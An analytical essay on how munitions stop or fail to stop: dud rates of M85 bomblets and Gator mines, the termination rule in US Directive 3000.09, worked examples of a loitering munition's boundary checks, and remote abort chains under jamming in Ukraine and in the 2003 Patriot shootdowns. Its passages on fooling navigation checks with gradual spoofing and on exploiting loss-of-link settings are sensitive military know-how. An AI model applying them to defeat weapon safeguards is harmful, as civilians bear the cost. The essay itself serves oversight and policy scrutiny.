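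Several things could stop the slide. As the bomblets left the spinning shell, one could lever against the next and crush the slide's slot. Some collided in the air, lost their ribbons, or were hit by fragments from others that had exploded too early. Such damage was more likely when the shell spun faster, as it does with a larger propellant charge. In tests in Norway, failures rose from 0.92% with the smaller charge to 1.47% with the larger one. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows which charge its gunners used in Lebanon, but armies normally fire this kind of long-range shell with a high charge, so the bomblets may well have spun faster than any in the tests.

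Spin would mostly explain bomblets that never armed, and those were only about half the duds in Lebanon. In Norway, nine of the 104 duds were armed, or about 0.1% of the bomblets tested. In Lebanon, armed duds made up about 5% of the bomblets, some fifty times the Norwegian rate, while the rate of unarmed duds was only about five times as high. So something else must have gone wrong after arming. Some of the duds had landed on hard, level ground with their delays burnt out, which points to a bad detonator or another faulty explosive part.

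Age is one possible cause. The bomblets in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were 16 years old, while those in the Norwegian tests were eight or nine. King and colleagues doubted that this had much effect, because Israel had stored its ammunition well. But they also quoted a US Army fuze specialist who warned that burning delays are notoriously sensitive to ageing, and that no test can substitute for actual ageing. Age is difficult to rule out with so few duds to examine.

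Soft ground, a well-known cause of duds, probably does not explain the difference between Norway and Lebanon. The Norwegian range was flat gravel, and most of the ground at the three Lebanese sites was also hard and stony. A bomblet that lands in mud or snow may not hit hard enough to set off its impact fuze, and King and colleagues expected the M85 to do even worse in soft soil or thick vegetation.

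Ground conditions probably mattered more in Kuwait. An ADAM or RAAM mine has to come to rest within 30 seconds of landing or it will not arm. Rocks and plants can stop tripwires from deploying, and scatterable mines may break up on concrete. Between 5% and 15% of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges. During the war, Marines saw blowing sand cover surface mines and expose buried ones, so sand may have hidden some duds from the clearance teams.

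A test also removes most human error. Gunners under pressure can set a fuze wrongly, so that the shell opens too low or not at all. The M85 study left such shells out because it was measuring the bomblets. At the Bafliyah site, three shells that had not opened properly left 43 duds, and one that had opened normally left six. The owner of the olive trees there faced the duds from all four shells, which amounted to a quarter of their bomblets.

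Some of the gap comes from what people count. The M85's manufacturer advertised a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which covered only armed duds. King and colleagues calculated that the comparable figure in Lebanon was about 5%, or 83 times as high. Germany proposed a treaty limit of 1% on "dangerous" duds. If only one dud in ten was armed, as in the Norwegian tests, a weapon could meet that limit with a total failure rate of 10%. The mine protocol has a similar loophole because its limits apply only to "activated" mines.

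Averages can also hide results from the worst conditions. Norway published the 1.11% average, though its result was above the country's 1% limit with one propellant charge and below it with the other. The British defence ministry combined a 2.3% result from one trial with 0.74% from factory acceptance tests and reported 1.9%. Neither calculation was dishonest, but a commander firing at long range needs the figure for that range.

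### Why deminers treat a failed mine as live

A deminer who finds a mine or bomblet cannot tell by looking whether it can still explode, and moving it to find out could be fatal. In one Gator test, an anti-vehicle mine did not explode when testers triggered it, but activated when somebody picked it up and shook it.

Norwegian researchers tested whether rough handling would set off unarmed duds, expecting to show that it would not. They took 95 M85 duds and 41 of a similar type, and put most of them in cement mixers for up to half an hour each to imitate careless handling or a ride in a truck. Of 133 duds, 32 exploded, including 18 of the 93 M85s (19%).

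The M85 has a locking pin that should hold the slide in place unless the bomblet is spinning very fast, and the manufacturer claimed that nobody could arm a dud by hand. But the vibration and knocks in the mixer apparently freed it. In another test, one light hammer blow to an inert bomblet moved the slide into the armed position. The arming mechanism in an unarmed dud had only stopped partway, and a child playing with the bomblet could start it again.

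This evidence does not apply directly to a mine with an electronic fuze and a flat battery. Shaking such a mine will not recharge the battery, but a deminer cannot be sure the battery is flat, especially if the mine never armed.

US teams are supposed to wait 22 days before they start clearing Gator duds, according to an explosives expert at the Pentagon whom GAO interviewed. This is the longest timer setting, 15 days, plus a safety margin of about 50 percent. The teams should then normally blow up each dud where it lies, from a distance. They do not wait for the batteries to die and then collect the mines as scrap, even though the Pentagon says the batteries run out within 90 to 120 days.

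The waiting period only works if the team knows when the mines landed, and in the Gulf War it often would not have known. An Army report found that the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and that US ground units had manoeuvred through the minefields without knowing they existed.

Clearing duds is dangerous even for people with some training. Seven US Army engineers died while clearing unexploded bomblets, not mines, at an Iraqi airfield. An explosives expert advising them on Gator duds and other submunitions thought they had probably died of ignorance. In Kuwait, 84 workers died in the clean-up of all types of ordnance. Civilians face the same danger without training. In April 2007, a woman in the Lebanese village of Aynata was killed when she disturbed a buried M85 dud while gardening.

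Confidence in the mechanism can also change how soldiers use the weapon. King and colleagues cite a Human Rights Watch finding that British forces in Iraq took less care with the M85 because they had been promised a low failure rate. In the Gulf War, by contrast, some commanders avoided using mines in areas their own troops might later cross because the weapons were unreliable. If self-destruction makes a commander more willing to fire into a town, it could leave more duds there even though a smaller percentage fail.

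### Recent use and the state of the evidence

Some European governments are reconsidering submunitions. Lithuania has left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the 2008 treaty that bans most of these weapons, and argued that submunitions now have better safety and self-destruct mechanisms. Norwegian People's Aid rejects that argument in its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) and has reissued the M85 study with its text unchanged. The organisation accepts that new types of self-destruct mechanism have appeared since 2008, notably in Russia, but maintains that no submunition on the market or in development changes the study's main conclusions.

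Norwegian People's Aid campaigns against these weapons and cites no measured failure rates for the new Russian types, so its view of them is a judgment based on experience. Its argument about scale is better supported. Israel fired about four million submunitions of all kinds into Lebanon in 2006, and even a 1% failure rate would have left roughly 40,000 duds.

The cluster shells that the United States has supplied to Ukraine do not show how well self-destruct mechanisms work, because their bomblets are an older type without them. Norwegian People's Aid estimates from clearance work, in *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, that at least 20% of these M42 and M46 bomblets fail. There does not yet appear to be a public field count of self-destructing mines in Ukraine comparable to the counts from Kuwait and Lebanon. Such a count would require access to the ground,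 a record of how many mines had landed there, and a way to tell one army's duds from the other's.

In 1998 the US president directed the Pentagon to develop alternatives that would let it end its use of all anti-personnel mines, including self-destructing ones, outside Korea by 2003. Later administrations rewrote that policy, so the 1998 directive does not establish what US forces may do now.

The mines reported in Iran in March 2026 apparently came from the Gator system, so it may still be in use. GAO counted nearly 1.2 million Gator mines in American stocks in 2002. If the mines in Iran came from those stocks, they were at least 23 years old, much older than the M85s that Israel fired into Lebanon.

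## Engagement termination under US Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 sets a stopping rule for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that, unlike a mine's timer, depends on what their users intended. The version the Department of Defense issued in January 2023 requires a weapon to complete its attack within a timeframe, a geographic area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions." If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing."

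The commander decides how tight these limits are. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, takes the rule to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive, so his reading has some authority. But the directive sets no maximum duration or area. A commander could intend an attack anywhere in a province at any time over two days, and a weapon that stayed inside those limits would comply.

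Terminating an engagement can leave the weapon active. A loitering munition that breaks off its dive might look for another target, fly home or crash, and the directive does not specify which it should do. If it crashes with a live warhead, it becomes unexploded ordnance, which the directive does not cover.

The duty is also indirect for most weapons. Under the directive, testing, training and doctrine will "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons keep to the limits. Named officials must verify that a weapon's design includes this behaviour only if the weapon needs senior approval.

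### From the 2012 text to the 2023 text

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. It was due to expire after ten years unless the Department of Defense renewed it or certified it as current. In May 2017 the department made changes that it described as administrative, and the revised text no longer had an expiry date. The 2023 version differs from the 2012 version in several ways that affect how a weapon stops or who checks it.

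| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to them | Terminate, or "seek" operator input | Terminate, or "obtain" operator input |
| What testing and training must do | "Ensure" that weapons comply | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its link | Must not select and engage new targets by itself | No specific rule |
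| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Supervised weapons protecting crewed bases and platforms | Also weapons based elsewhere, and weapons protecting uncrewed vehicles |
| Waiver of senior review | Could not cover the legal review | No stated exception |

The geographic limit closed a gap, because a time limit restricts where a weapon can go only by limiting how far it can fly.

The change from "seek" to "obtain" could matter when a link fails. A weapon could seek input by sending a request that nobody received, but it obtains input only if someone answers. So if a weapon has lost its link and cannot finish within its limits, the 2023 wording seems to require it to break off the engagement. A weapon that can still finish within its limits may carry on without a link.

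Scharre calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure." It is also more realistic, because no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave in every battle. But the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

The 2023 text omits the 2012 rule on lost communications. The rule covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as a missile carried by a drone. If the link degraded or failed, the weapon could still attack a target an operator had already selected, but could not choose a new one.

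Dropping this rule may have changed less than it seems, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets once the link fails has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 text normally requires senior review for such weapons. But the old rule required designers to prevent this behaviour even when nobody intended it. The current exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the department intends them to function, so it does not address a fault that has the same effect.

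The wider exemption for defensive weapons also affects how people can stop them. Scharre reads the 2012 text as requiring people to be located with the weapon so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now a supervised weapon can defend a base from somewhere else without senior approval. The department could also put a weapon such as Aegis, a naval air-defence system with autonomous modes, on an uncrewed ship. People could then stop it only if a remote command worked.

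### How an intention becomes an onboard rule

Neither version explains how a weapon is supposed to check its commander's intentions. Someone has to translate them into conditions the weapon can measure.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy mobile missile launchers near a town before friendly troops arrive. Before launch, a planner programs a loitering munition with a circular area on the map, a deadline and a type of target. In flight, a satellite receiver tracks the munition's position, a clock keeps the time, and a camera with image-recognition software classifies each vehicle. The onboard software keeps comparing the position, time and vehicle type with the planner's limits, and breaks off the attack if any of them falls outside those limits.

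The munition cannot check anything the planner left out. If the commander also wants to spare a launcher parked beside a hospital, the planner has to exclude the hospital's grounds from the circle.

A hypothetical example shows how the limits interact. The munition flies at 30 metres per second, including in its dive, and its battery lasts 40 minutes. The permitted area is a circle with a 3 km radius, centred 18 km from the launch point. The attack must end within 25 minutes of launch.

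| Time after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 min 20 s | The munition enters the circle and starts searching |
| 24 min 10 s | Last moment to start a dive at a target 1.5 km away |
| 25 min | Deadline for completing an attack |
| 40 min | The battery runs out |

It may attack only while three conditions hold:

- The target is inside the circle and will still be there at the predicted moment of impact.
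- The time since launch, plus the time needed to reach the target, is no more than 25 minutes.
- The software labels the target a missile launcher with at least 90% confidence.

The second condition includes the flight to the target because the directive limits when a weapon can complete an engagement. If the munition finds a launcher 1.5 km away at 24 minutes 30 seconds, it would hit the launcher 20 seconds too late. It must abandon the attack or get an operator's permission to continue.

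The software also has to repeat the checks during the dive. A dive from 1.5 km takes 50 seconds, and a launcher driving at 36 km/h covers 500 metres in that time. A munition that checked the boundary only before the dive could therefore follow a launcher from 200 metres inside the boundary to 300 metres outside it.

The limits greatly reduce the area at risk. Without them, the munition could fly 72 km in any direction before its battery ran out, so it could reach about 16,000 square kilometres. A 25-minute limit alone, as in the 2012 text, would reduce that area to about 6,400 square kilometres, and adding the circle would reduce it to 28.

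The deadline also determines whether the munition can return after it breaks off. At 25 minutes it has enough charge left to fly 27 km, and the far edge of the circle is 21 km from the launch point, so it can return from anywhere in the permitted area. With a 30-minute deadline it would have only 18 km left. If it broke off at the far edge, it could come down 3 km short of its own side with a live warhead, even though it had stayed within every limit.

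### A wrong position and a wrong target

The boundary check is only as accurate as the position it uses. With an error of 100 metres, about 2% of the ground where the check would allow an attack would lie outside the commander's circle. The planner can correct for this by shortening the circle's radius by 100 metres, which reduces the permitted area by about 7%.

Suppose instead that a false satellite signal shifts the munition's estimated position by 4 km. The circle it searches is then centered 4 km from the one its commander drew. The two circles overlap by only 22%, so 78% of the area where the munition can attack is outside the commander's circle. It may also fail to attack a launcher inside the commander's circle because the launcher appears to be outside. A safety margin would not help, because it would have to be 4 km, which is more than the circle's radius.

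The software could easily detect a 4 km jump in position within one second, because the munition flies only 30 metres in that time. A gradual shift is harder to detect. If the software checks position only against airspeed and heading, a 4 km shift over ten minutes looks much like the effect of wind, because it amounts to less than 7 metres per second.

A misidentified target is worse because the limits may not prevent an attack on it even when every position is correct. Fourteen minutes after launch, the camera detects a milk tanker 1 km from the centre of the circle, and the software labels it a missile launcher with 93% confidence. The munition attacks because the tanker is inside the boundary, can be reached well before the deadline, and has been labelled as a permitted type of target.

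The check on target type cannot correct this error, because it relies on the software that made the mistake. The munition also will not refer the decision to an operator, because nothing indicates a problem. If the planner had set the threshold at 95%, this tanker would have been spared, but the munition would have missed some real launchers, and other tankers might score 96%.

Tight limits reduce the frequency of such mistakes. Suppose the software mislabels one civilian vehicle in 1,000, the errors are independent, and the munition would inspect 200 civilian vehicles during its search. If it finds no real launcher first, the chance that it mislabels at least one is about 18%. Halving the radius of the circle cuts the area to a quarter, so if the vehicles are evenly spread, the munition would inspect only 50 and the chance would fall to about 5%.

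An area limit alone does not determine what an autonomous weapon strikes inside the area. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that operators directed the drone to the station and its software then picked the specific target, apparently propane tanks. A limit drawn around the station would not have stopped this attack. The operators may have wanted to hit the station, so the strike is not clear evidence of a misidentification, and the US directive does not bind Russia.

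### Testing, deactivation and the governable principle

Because the onboard checks can fail in these ways, testing is important. The directive requires realistic tests to show that weapons function as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures." For the munition in the example, the tests should include opponents who transmit false satellite signals and park inflatable launchers beside real trucks. The 2012 version referred only to "adaptive adversaries." Under the new wording, testers must include countermeasures, but they could leave out any that seem too difficult for an enemy to carry out.

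Software updates create another problem, because a change to one function can damage another. The directive addresses this with operating states and a state transition matrix, which describes how a system can move from one state to another. The munition might have states for searching, diving and breaking off. If an update removed the route from diving to breaking off, the munition could no longer abandon an attack it had started. The directive calls for tests after any change to confirm that critical safety features still work, and says that changes to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system.

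Before fielding, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This protects people from munitions launched after the fix, but not from one already in the air.

Directive 3000.09 requires that operators have clear procedures for activating and deactivating "system functions" and feedback on the system's status. It does not require them to be able to do this after launch or from a distance, so a switch that turns off target selection while the munition is still on its launcher might satisfy the wording. The rule for supervised weapons is stronger because, by definition, their operators must be able to end an engagement. Doing so still depends on a person noticing a problem in time and on a communications link that the enemy has not jammed.

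The directive's broadest stopping rule comes from the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Under the "governable" principle, the department will design AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior." This rule is broader than engagement termination because it applies even when a system has not breached a limit. For example, it would cover a munition that circled a school for no reason, even if the school were inside the munition's permitted area.

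But a person or monitoring software has to recognize that the behaviour is unintended. The attack on the milk tanker looks like a successful attack until a person sees what the target is. The principle does not specify who should monitor the weapon or whether deactivation should be automatic. It also applies only to AI capabilities, so it may not cover an older weapon with simple programmed rules, although the termination clause still applies to that weapon.

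### Which weapons need senior approval

The hypothetical munition would need senior approval because it chooses its own targets and is meant for attack. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it before formal development. It would need a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

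Before development, these officials verify that the design would keep attacks within the intended limits, or else terminate them or get operator input. The checks before fielding include test results, safety and anti-tamper features, deactivation procedures and a legal review, but nobody has to certify separately that the finished weapon meets the earlier requirement. Good tests should still reveal a munition that attacks outside its limits.

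Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

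The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is oddly broad. Scharre notes that it does not require the weapon to be for local defence against sudden or massed attacks, a condition that applies when the weapon is protecting people.

Exempt weapons must still meet the termination rule and be tested. The department must also require programmes to document why they are exempt, which Scharre describes as adding a box to check in the buying process. Before 2023, a weapon could go through that process without anyone asking whether it needed a review.

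The munition could avoid the review if an operator selected every launcher and its designers removed the mode in which it selects targets without an operator. Restoring that mode in a later update would require the review again. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Adding supply trucks to the munition's targets would probably be a substantial difference. Scharre thinks this rule, introduced in 2023, is among the most consequential changes to the directive.

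In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 text named three offices, joined by "and," that could request a waiver. The 2023 text names four, joined by "or," so any one of them can ask, and it sets no expiry date for a waiver. A waiver does not remove the policy on terminating engagements, the testing requirements or the military services' duty to conduct legal reviews. A weapon fielded under a waiver should therefore still end an engagement when it cannot keep to its limits, but the three officials would not have checked that it does.

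### What outsiders can check

The directive gives no number for how reliably a weapon must break off an engagement. It puts the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability," but sets none itself. Scharre expected that work to help answer how safe an autonomous weapon has to be. If 15% of a type of drone flew past their boundary, critics would have no figure in the directive to compare that with, whereas the mine protocol provides one.

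The directive does not require the department to publish its approvals, refusals or waivers, so it is hard to tell how the termination rule has worked in practice, or even which weapons have been reviewed. Just Security says the natural reading of the policy is that US forces may not currently deploy offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and that it knows of no reports that they have. It adds that some projects could eventually produce such weapons, including Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

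In June 2026, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets," as reported in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The statement describes what the department was doing at the time and does not commit it to anything.

The department can also rewrite the rule. Deputy secretaries approved the 2012 and 2023 versions, and a later deputy secretary could drop the termination clause without any other state's consent. A country that wanted to weaken the mine protocol would have to persuade the other parties or withdraw openly.

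### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, the president ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September (Office of the Federal Register, *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. A 2 December article on the department's latest plans for autonomous weapons, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), does not mention one. The department may have issued a new version without publishing it, so the 2023 version is the latest public text but may no longer be in force.

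The order gives little detail about what should change. The White House wants the new directive to fit a policy under which military AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take "corrective action as needed." Breaking off an attack would count as corrective action, but a software fix made a week later might also count. The memorandum does not mention engagement termination.

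No company or adversary may have the ability to disable an AI system that US forces depend on. This appears to bar a manufacturer from keeping a stop command for itself.

Observers disagree about where the policy is heading. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious stance than the administration took in 2025, whereas EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the order speeds up deployment and pays only lip service to rights. The order supports both readings, since it calls for faster adoption and for rigorous testing. Little about the termination clause follows from either reading, because the Pentagon could keep, tighten or remove the clause and still comply with the order.

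The Pentagon's targeting doctrine may be a better guide to what the Pentagon wants. The department approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg obtained a copy. According to NDTV's syndicated version of Bloomberg's report, the doctrine anticipates a move from systems in which a person initiates an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring," and says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems." It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war.

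The doctrine does not amend the directive, which already allows autonomous weapons that pass the senior review, but it makes the ability to stop an attack more important. A person who has to start each attack can prevent one by doing nothing, but if the AI starts a mistaken attack, the person monitoring has to notice and intervene, or the onboard limits have to stop it.

The department is meanwhile trying to field these weapons faster. Vincent reports that the department wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach its first operational stage by October 2027. The Army plans to speed up fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

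Reviews of weapons that shoot down drones are already getting shorter. A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September calls for their legal reviews to be finished within 10 days of reviewers receiving the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services also may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Many of these weapons defend bases and attack only equipment, so they are probably exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them. In that case, the faster legal and safety reviews are among the main checks they still face.

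## Stopping a weapon by remote command

To stop a weapon from a distance, a person has to notice that something is wrong, decide to intervene and send a command. The communications link must deliver the command, and the weapon must authenticate it, or check that it comes from someone entitled to give it, and act on it before impact. If any step fails, the attack continues unless a limit set before launch ends it.

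Operators can already call off or redirect several weapons after launch. A Switchblade's operator can make it abandon its dive and go back to circling. Newer versions of the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, have a satellite link through which controllers can send them to a different target in flight. Operators of Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, can abort an interceptor after launch, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years.

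Test ranges use a more drastic form of remote stop called flight termination. A missile on a test flight carries a receiver connected to an explosive charge or to a device that shuts off the engine. A safety officer tracks the missile and sends the command if the missile crosses a boundary set before the flight. The officer has one missile to watch, a reserved radio frequency, an empty area for the wreckage to fall in and no jamming, but few of these conditions hold in combat.

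Not every stop removes the danger. A wave-off leaves a live munition in the air, and redirecting a missile only moves the explosion.

### Twenty seconds to stop a dive

A stop command works only if it takes effect before the weapon arrives:

distance to target ÷ speed > detection time + decision time + transmission time + action time

A munition 1,000 m from its target and flying at 50 m/s will hit in 20 seconds. If, for example, the operator takes 3 seconds to see on the video that the target is a bus and 5 seconds to decide, the command takes 1 second to transmit, and the munition takes 2 seconds to turn away, stopping the attack takes 11 seconds and leaves 9 to spare. The last moment to send the command is 3 seconds before impact, when the munition is 150 m from the bus.

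A faster weapon leaves the operator less time. A missile flying at 250 m/s would cover the same kilometre in 4 seconds, less than the operator needs to decide. To have 11 seconds, the operator would have to start looking when the missile was at least 2,750 m away, and at that distance a bus may be only a few pixels on the screen.

If the same operator supervises ten munitions and watches each video feed for 3 seconds in turn, a full round takes 30 seconds. When one munition starts a 20-second dive at the wrong target, the operator has to reach its feed within the first 9 seconds, because the remaining steps take 11. If the dive starts at a random point in the round, the chance of this is 9 in 30, or 30%. To be sure of reaching every feed in time, the operator could supervise at most three munitions.

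Simultaneous mistakes are harder still to stop. If all ten munitions dive at once, the operator needs 8 seconds to deal with each one. The first turns away after 11 seconds and the second after 19, but the command to the third goes out 4 seconds after it has hit. A single button that stopped all ten would solve this, though it would also cancel any attacks that were going as planned, so the operator might hesitate to press it.

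Software could flag doubtful attacks so that the operator doesn't have to search for them, but it would not flag one like the attack on the milk tanker, where it rates a wrong decision as high-confidence.

### How the chain weakens

The chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances for each step, if each figure assumes the earlier steps succeeded. The rates below are illustrative and do not come from any real weapon. For ten munitions, the figure in the first row is the 30% chance of reaching the feed in time multiplied by a 90% chance of then spotting the mistake.

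| Step | One munition, clear link | One munition, jammed link | Ten munitions, clear link | Ten munitions, jammed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator notices in time | 90% | 90% | 27% | 27% |
| The operator decides to stop the attack | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The operator sends the right command to the right munition | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| The link delivers it | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
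| The munition accepts it as genuine | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| The munition turns away in time | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| **The attack stops** | **60%** | **22%** | **18%** | **7%** |

In the first column, each step works at least 80% of the time, but the full sequence works only 60% of the time. Perfecting the munition's own electronics would barely help, because the last two steps, which depend on them, already work almost every time. Improving the link's reliability from 80% to 95% would raise the overall success rate to 71%.

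The jammed columns are probably too optimistic, because jamming that blocks the command may also spoil the video, making the operator less likely to notice the mistake. An authentication check strict enough to keep out forged commands may also reject a genuine one that arrives garbled.

### What silence means

Designers have at least five loss-of-link behaviours to choose from.

| Behaviour after losing the link | What a jammer achieves | What control the operator has left |
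|---|---|---|
| Crashes or destroys itself | Stops the attack | None, and the wreckage or warhead falls wherever the munition happens to be |
| Flies home or to a safe point | Stops the attack | May recover the munition, if its navigation still works |
| Circles and waits | Delays the attack, perhaps until the battery runs out | Can still stop it if the signal returns |
| Continues against a target the operator has chosen | Does not stop the attack | Cannot call it off |
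| Continues searching and chooses its own target | Does not stop the attack | Cannot call it off or influence the choice |

Jamming defeats a munition designed to stop when it loses contact with its operator. An enemy might also benefit from jamming one designed to continue without contact, because the operator can then no longer intervene. For example, the enemy may have set out decoys that the operator would have recognized.

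The setting can also change during the flight. Under the 2012 directive, for example, a semi-autonomous weapon that lost its communications link could attack only a target that had already been selected. Such a rule cannot protect a school bus that pulls up beside the target after the link is lost.

Designers also decide how long a gap in messages counts as a lost link. Suppose the munition is sent a message every 2 seconds confirming that the attack may go on, for a total of ten during a 20-second dive. If each message independently has an 80% chance of getting through and the munition aborts after missing one, it will abort 89% of its attacks without any enemy action. If it aborts only after missing three in a row, it will abort about 5%.

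An adversary still benefits from jamming under the more tolerant setting, because the munition abandons 86% of its attacks when jamming cuts message delivery to 30%. This setting also means that the munition detects a lost link only after 6 seconds without a message, and it flies 300 m in that time. If the link fails less than 300 m from the target, the munition hits before it detects the loss.

### Jamming and its workarounds in Ukraine

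Jamming is routine in Ukraine, but both sides have found ways to keep attacking despite it. Many of their drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* concludes that Russian jamming of control links has not broken Ukraine's small-drone force, partly because the radios hop between frequencies. Russian jammers are apparently much better at drowning out signals with noise than at systematically imitating them. For both sides, the video link is a greater weakness than the control link.

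A pilot who loses the video feed may still be able to send a stop command, but can't see whether the attack needs stopping. A standing order to abort whenever the feed fails would restore the check, but it would also let the enemy stop attacks by jamming the feed, just as jamming can stop a munition that aborts when it loses contact.

Links can also fail because of a decision made far from the battlefield. On 1 February 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) found that the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges. Russia was looking for substitutes and using mesh networks, in which radios relay each other's signals, to support long-range drone communications.

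Some electronic warfare targets satellite navigation rather than the link to a pilot. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*, an article about Russia's Shahed-type attack drones, reports an estimate from the same institute covering two months. Shaheds usually fly a preset route by satellite navigation, so most of these losses probably came from jammed or falsified navigation signals. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how often a stop command would get through.

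A drone can receive commands and send video through a fibre-optic cable that it unspools behind it, instead of by radio, so a jammer cannot break the link. ThePrint's *From Turkey-made Bayraktars to fibre-optic FPVs* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone trailing such a cable towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, in a sector with heavy jamming. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* also reports that Ukraine guides one-way attack drones by cable.

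Fibre is probably the best link in use in Ukraine for a stop command, because the pilot can watch the target and call off the attack until the last few seconds. But a cable can snag or snap, so the designer still has to decide what the drone does if it loses the link. According to The Kyiv Independent, the price of a 50 km spool has also risen from around $300 to around $2,500, about seven times the price of a cheap radio-controlled FPV drone. The increase hurts Russia more than Ukraine, because Russia relies more on cable. An army that cannot afford the cable has to go back to radio or let the drone do more on its own.

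With onboard terminal guidance, a drone can finish its attack without a link to the pilot. The pilot picks a target, and a small computer with a camera keeps the drone aimed at it during the final approach. The quadcopters in the June 2025 airfield strikes reportedly worked this way. Armies often place jammers near the things they want to protect, so the link is most likely to fail in the last seconds of the attack.

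Suppose the link in the earlier example fails after 10 seconds, when the munition is 500 m from the target. The operator needs 9 seconds to look, decide and get the command through, so the margin shrinks from 9 seconds to 1. Fibre and onboard guidance both solve the problem of jamming, but only fibre still lets the pilot call off the attack. No public figures appear to exist on how often pilots in Ukraine try to abort an attack, or how often they succeed.

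### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

A reliable link does not help if the person using it sees no reason to intervene. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, although people were supervising the system both times.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at night on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their display then indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. They queried it with their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide,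 and they fired in self-defence.

The Patriot crew had a minute, three times the total time available in the earlier example, but almost everything they could see supported the wrong conclusion. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Patriot software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them.

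The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Accounts differ on whether a person decided to fire. In the British account, the crew launched the missile. Breaking Defense, drawing on Hawley's work, reports that Patriot batteries were then in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator approves.

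US Central Command blamed the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system for the misidentification and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned how the US Army had programmed Patriot, trained its crews or operated the battery.

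Hawley reports that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that people could check again before the system fired. This safeguard failed on 2 April near Karbala, when two interceptors destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

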